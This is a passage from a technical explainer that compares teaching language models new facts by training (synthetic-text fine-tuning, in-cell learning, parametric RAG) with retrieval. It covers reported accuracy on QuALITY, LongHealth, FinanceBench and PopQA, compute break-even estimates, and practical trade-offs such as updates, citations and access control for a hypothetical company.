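3. Train on equal amounts of both, with 10% ordinary web text as replay.

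Training on an equal mix of questions and documents raised Llama 3.1 8B to 67.0% on QuALITY, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. Focal Rewriting raised it to 68.2%. Mixtures weighted heavily towards either questions or documents did worse than the equal mix.

The questions seem to teach a skill as well as facts. A model trained on study texts about the QuALITY stories did better on those stories when Han and colleagues added questions about medical documents to its training. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports this explanation.

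Two models in that experiment learned the same facts equally well as plain statements. When asked for them in the form of a list, which neither had seen in training, one gave the right answer 97.7% of the time and the other never did.

Han and colleagues then tested the full recipe on two models with 8 billion weights and on two more collections, LongHealth (400 clinical documents) and FinanceBench (1,367 company documents):

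| Questions | Model | Trained, no documents | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

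Training beat retrieval in five of the six settings, by an average of 2.6%, or about 1.6 percentage points. Training and retrieval together beat retrieval alone in all six, by an average of 9.1%, or 5.9 points.

### How strong the retrieval baseline was

The search in these tests was good. An 8-billion-weight embedding model found 128 passages, and a re-ranker of the same size picked the best eight. The reader was weaker because it was the same small model before it was trained. In the Active Reading tests, a model of that size used documents much less effectively than a 70-billion-weight model. A company that uses retrieval can switch to a stronger reader without preparing its documents again.

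The trained model had also practised answering questions with explanations, and the reader had not. Since practice on medical questions improved answers about stories, some of the trained model's lead probably comes from this practice. A fairer test would train the reader to answer from passages. It might also give the reader the whole story, which averages only 6,000 tokens, because a question about a character's motives can depend on scenes spread across more than eight passages.

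Of the five wins, only Llama's lead on QuALITY is clearly larger than chance would produce. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so chance alone can shift each score by about 4 points, and with LongHealth's 400 questions it can still shift them by more than 2. The results are good evidence that heavy training can match this kind of retrieval system, but only weak evidence that it is better.

None of the three collections tests what happens when a fact changes. A short story has no newer version, and the model starts with no firm answer for training to replace, unlike the case where training must replace Berg with Osei. The tests therefore measure how well a model adds knowledge. Han and colleagues used replay to limit forgetting but left a closer study of it for later work. FinanceBench is closest to a company's needs, and the two models gave opposite results on it.

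### When the search is the weak point

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, tested both methods on facts that the models mostly didn't know, and varied how hard the facts were to find. Their training method works on compressed models. Developers often store each weight as one of 16 levels to save memory, so a whole range of values ends up as the same level. In-cell learning moves each weight only within its range:

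new weight = stored weight + M × tanh(z)

M is how far the weight can move within its range, and z is the number that training adjusts. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave that range. Compressing the updated model gives back the original file, and the owner can undo the update by subtracting it.

The researchers took 2,000 facts from PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata entries, about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 300 views a month. They stated each fact in three short sentences and used these both as the training text and as the documents to search. The store also held 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. In one version the sentences stood alone, and in the other each sat in the middle of an unrelated paragraph, to imitate a store of long documents cut into pieces.

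| Method | Qwen3 1.7B, sentences alone | Qwen3 1.7B, inside paragraphs | Qwen3 4B, sentences alone | Qwen3 4B, inside paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 15.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Training | 81.8% | 81.7% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Word search (BM25), five passages | 97.7% | 73.8% | 98.3% | 74.9% |
| Embedding search, five passages | 98.7% | 40.5% | 98.9% | 41.6% |
| Training and BM25 | 97.2% | 81.4% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
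| Right passages supplied | 98.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

With the sentences alone, retrieval answered nearly every question, while the trained models missed 10% to 18%. Placing the sentences inside paragraphs didn't affect the trained models, which don't search, but it made retrieval less accurate than training. The bottom row shows that the models could still read the paragraphs, so the errors came from the search. BM25 found the answer for 80% of the questions, and the embedding search found it for only 49%.

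This search was much weaker than the one Han and colleagues used, with a small embedding model and no re-ranker. Also, few real documents place a fact among sentences on a different subject. The result shows that training can beat retrieval from a badly prepared store. For a company with such a store, splitting the documents properly is probably cheaper than training a model.

Training also lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights lost 6 to 7 points, although they improved on school science questions.

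### Parametric RAG: a small set of weights for each passage

Parametric RAG is meant to combine the benefits of both methods by training a separate LoRA correction for every passage in the store. When a question arrives, the software retrieves passages as usual, but it adds their corrections to the model's weights instead of putting their text in the prompt. Retrievable Gradients, described earlier, is a similar method that stores one gradient per passage.

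In early reports, parametric RAG scored higher than ordinary retrieval. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that this was partly because the usual score, F1, penalises extra words. Asked what a singer had fractured in an accident, one system answered "her nose" and scored 1.0, while ordinary retrieval gave the same answer in a longer sentence and scored 0.33. When the researchers counted both kinds of answer as correct, ordinary retrieval did better on average with two small models, and parametric RAG did slightly better with a model of 7 billion weights.

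They then wrote 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and supplied the right passages so that search errors couldn't affect the result:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 8.5% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| Passages as weights | 13.5% | 9.2% | 20.3% |
| Passages as text | 64.2% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Both | 71.2% | 70.3% | 77.2% |

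The models learned very little from passages stored as weights. This is unsurprising, because each correction came from one rewording and three questions, while the methods that matched retrieval used more than a hundred times as much text as the original. The corrections helped more when combined with ordinary retrieval, adding 6 to 7 points (last row).

### Why combining them sometimes fails

Training improved results with retrieval in most of these studies but worsened them in Ovadia and colleagues' study, probably because of the training text. Ovadia and colleagues trained their models on articles and paraphrases, which can weaken a model's ability to answer from a prompt, while Han and colleagues and Tang and colleagues included questions and answers.

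Practice at answering questions about documents may also explain part of the gain. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained one general correction on questions about many documents and added it to ordinary retrieval. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need two articles, this raised the 7-billion-weight model's score from 67.3% to 73.0%. Corrections for the specific passages raised it to 80.7%, so the general correction produced a little under half of that gain without training on those passages. On another set of questions, a smaller model did better with the general correction than with the specific ones.

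Search errors can also cause a combined system to answer wrongly. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, BM25 search improved the accuracy of the 4-billion-weight model even when the facts were inside paragraphs. It slightly reduced the smaller model's accuracy, because a wrong passage could lead that model to change an answer it would otherwise have gotten right.

*Externalise the Memory* (2026) compares two ways an agent acting in an environment can use its past experience, by training on it or by looking it up. The researchers registered a prediction before the experiment that training would make retrieval almost unnecessary, but the agent with retrieval succeeded 23 percentage points more often than the one trained on the experience. Adding retrieval to a fixed set of weights raised success by 34 points. This evidence is only indirect, because experience of a task differs from a fact about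 a company.

### How many questions pay for the training

Training costs a lot once and then saves the model from reading passages with every question. The number of questions at which the two costs are equal depends on a few quantities. A model with N weights does about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, and about 6N for each token it trains on. If a model with M weights writes D tokens of training text, then

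cost of the update = 2MD + 6ND

Han and colleagues use this formula for their largest run, in which a 70-billion-weight model wrote 700 million tokens for an 8-billion-weight one. Writing took about 9.8 × 10¹⁹ operations and training 3.4 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁰. If retrieval adds P tokens to each prompt, it costs an extra 2NP operations per question. Dividing one by the other gives

break-even questions = (D / P) × (3 + M / N)

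Reading 2,000 extra tokens takes 3.2 × 10¹³ operations per question, so training uses less computation overall only after 350,000 × 11.75, or about 4.1 million, questions. If Halden Pumps's staff ask 1,000 questions a day, reaching that number takes 11 years.

The developer also pays this cost again with every full refresh, so one that refreshes monthly needs about 137,000 questions a day to break even. Training only on the documents that changed would cost less but would still require replay and a new round of tests.

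Other assumptions move the result a long way:

| Change to the estimate | Break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 million questions |
| Retrieval adds 500 tokens, not 2,000 | 16 million |
| Prompt caching removes 90% of the reading | 41 million |
| The 8-billion-weight model writes its own training text | 1.4 million |
| 227 million tokens of training text | 1.3 million |
| The search re-ranks 128 passages with another 8-billion-weight model | 240,000 |

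With prompt caching, the server keeps its processed form of a text and reuses it when another prompt begins with the same text. This helps most when every question comes with the same handbook, and much less when the passages change from question to question.

The two cheaper ways of training are somewhat less accurate. Han and colleagues got much better results when the larger model wrote the text. They estimate that Qwen3 8B needs 227 million tokens just to match retrieval on QuALITY. They also estimate that larger models need less text. A model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times the original amount, compared with 813 times for one with 1.7 billion.

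The last row resembles the search that Han and colleagues used. If each passage has 250 tokens, the re-ranker reads 32,000 tokens per question, 16 times as many as the model that answers. Their training therefore matched a form of retrieval that uses a lot of compute, and it would make up for its own compute much sooner by replacing that search than by replacing a simple keyword search.

The estimate leaves out some computation. The larger model has to read the source documents before it writes about them, and long prompts need somewhat more computation than 2N per token. Han and colleagues also trained for two passes, so if their figure of 700 million counts each token only once, the break-even point rises to 5.2 million questions.

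Training and retrieval both cost little at this scale. Han and colleagues estimate that their largest run would take 18.5 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, at its full rated speed. At a quarter of that speed and an assumed price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $220. For a small model, the staff time spent checking each update will usually cost more than the computing.

### The case for weights

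Yang argues in the thesis that a model should keep acquiring knowledge in its weights after pretraining, partly because the context window limits how much retrieved text it can use at once. Context windows are now much larger, and GPT-6 Astra's would hold most of the QuALITY collection. The limit still matters for questions that depend on thousands of documents together, such as how a company's contracts have changed over 20 years. The tests above don't show whether training helps with such questions, because most of their questions are about one document or a chain of two facts.

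The evidence is mixed on whether models can combine facts they learned in training. Liu and colleagues taught models which drug treats an illness and which ingredient the drug contains, then asked for the ingredient that treats the illness. When the models knew both facts, they combined them 81% to 95% of the time, compared with 34% to 53% for a similar chain of facts from pretraining. But in an earlier version, the training text never went from the illness to the drug, and the models could name the drug for only 4% to 8% of the illnesses. They could follow the chain only after the researchers wrote each step in the direction the question needed.

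Retrieval also has trouble with questions that require connecting several facts, because it has to find every one of them. On the same drug questions, BM25 led to the right answer 86% of the time with a small store and 68% after the researchers added 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. A trained model that also received one retrieved sentence reached 96%. Parametric RAG on its own scored only 32% on HotpotQA with the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 67% when the model read the text. Only thorough training lets a model connect facts, and a retrieved passage still helps.

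Liu and colleagues also stress that training keeps prompts short and needs no index. Their trained models read 75 tokens per question, compared with 90 to 827 for retrieval. Despite the shorter prompts, the trained 4-billion-weight model was slower, taking 0.72 seconds per question, compared with 0.33 seconds for the untrained model with five retrieved sentences. The delay probably comes from applying the correction separately from the compressed weights, so other training methods may avoid it.

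A system without an index has one less part that can fail or that outsiders can try to poison. The developer still needs the documents to write the training text, check the answers and train the next model.

### The case for a store

Ovadia and colleagues concluded in 2023 that retrieval was "a more reliable choice for knowledge injection". Later training methods have weakened their argument about accuracy, but the practical arguments for retrieval don't depend on it. Tang and colleagues, who favour combining the two methods, rate ordinary retrieval as easy to update, inspect and move to another model, and parametric RAG as poor on all three.

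Retrieval's clearest advantage is speed of change, because a training run has to finish and pass its tests before anyone can use the result. Repeated training also gets harder in some systems. Liu and colleagues taught a model six batches of 500 facts in a row. Without replaying earlier batches, the model kept only 19% of what it had learned from the first. With replay it kept 85%, but it learned less from each new batch. In a similar six-batch run with an 8-billion-weight model, recall of new facts fell from 76% for the first batch to 38% for the sixth. These figures may be worse than those for ordinary training, because in-cell learning has limited room by design.

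A single fact is also easier to delete from a store than from the weights. Undoing a weight update removes everything the model learned from it, so to delete one former employee's details, a developer would have to repeat the training without them. Parametric RAG avoids this because it keeps a separate correction to the weights for each passage.

Citations are harder to replace. A model that answers from its weights has no passage to cite, and it may invent a source if asked for one. The software could search for a supporting document afterward, but then the company needs a document store anyway. In the study of German statutes, the reader also needed the version of the law in force on a particular date, which a dated record can show, unlike a closed-book answer.

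Access control may determine whether a company with confidential documents chooses training or retrieval. A retrieval system can check a user's permissions before it searches. Once a model has learned payroll data in training, any user can ask about it, and instructing the model to keep salaries private is a much weaker safeguard than keeping the software from opening the payroll file. Halden Pumps could train a separate correction for each department and load only those an employee is allowed to use, but it would have to update and test all of them whenever a shared fact changed.
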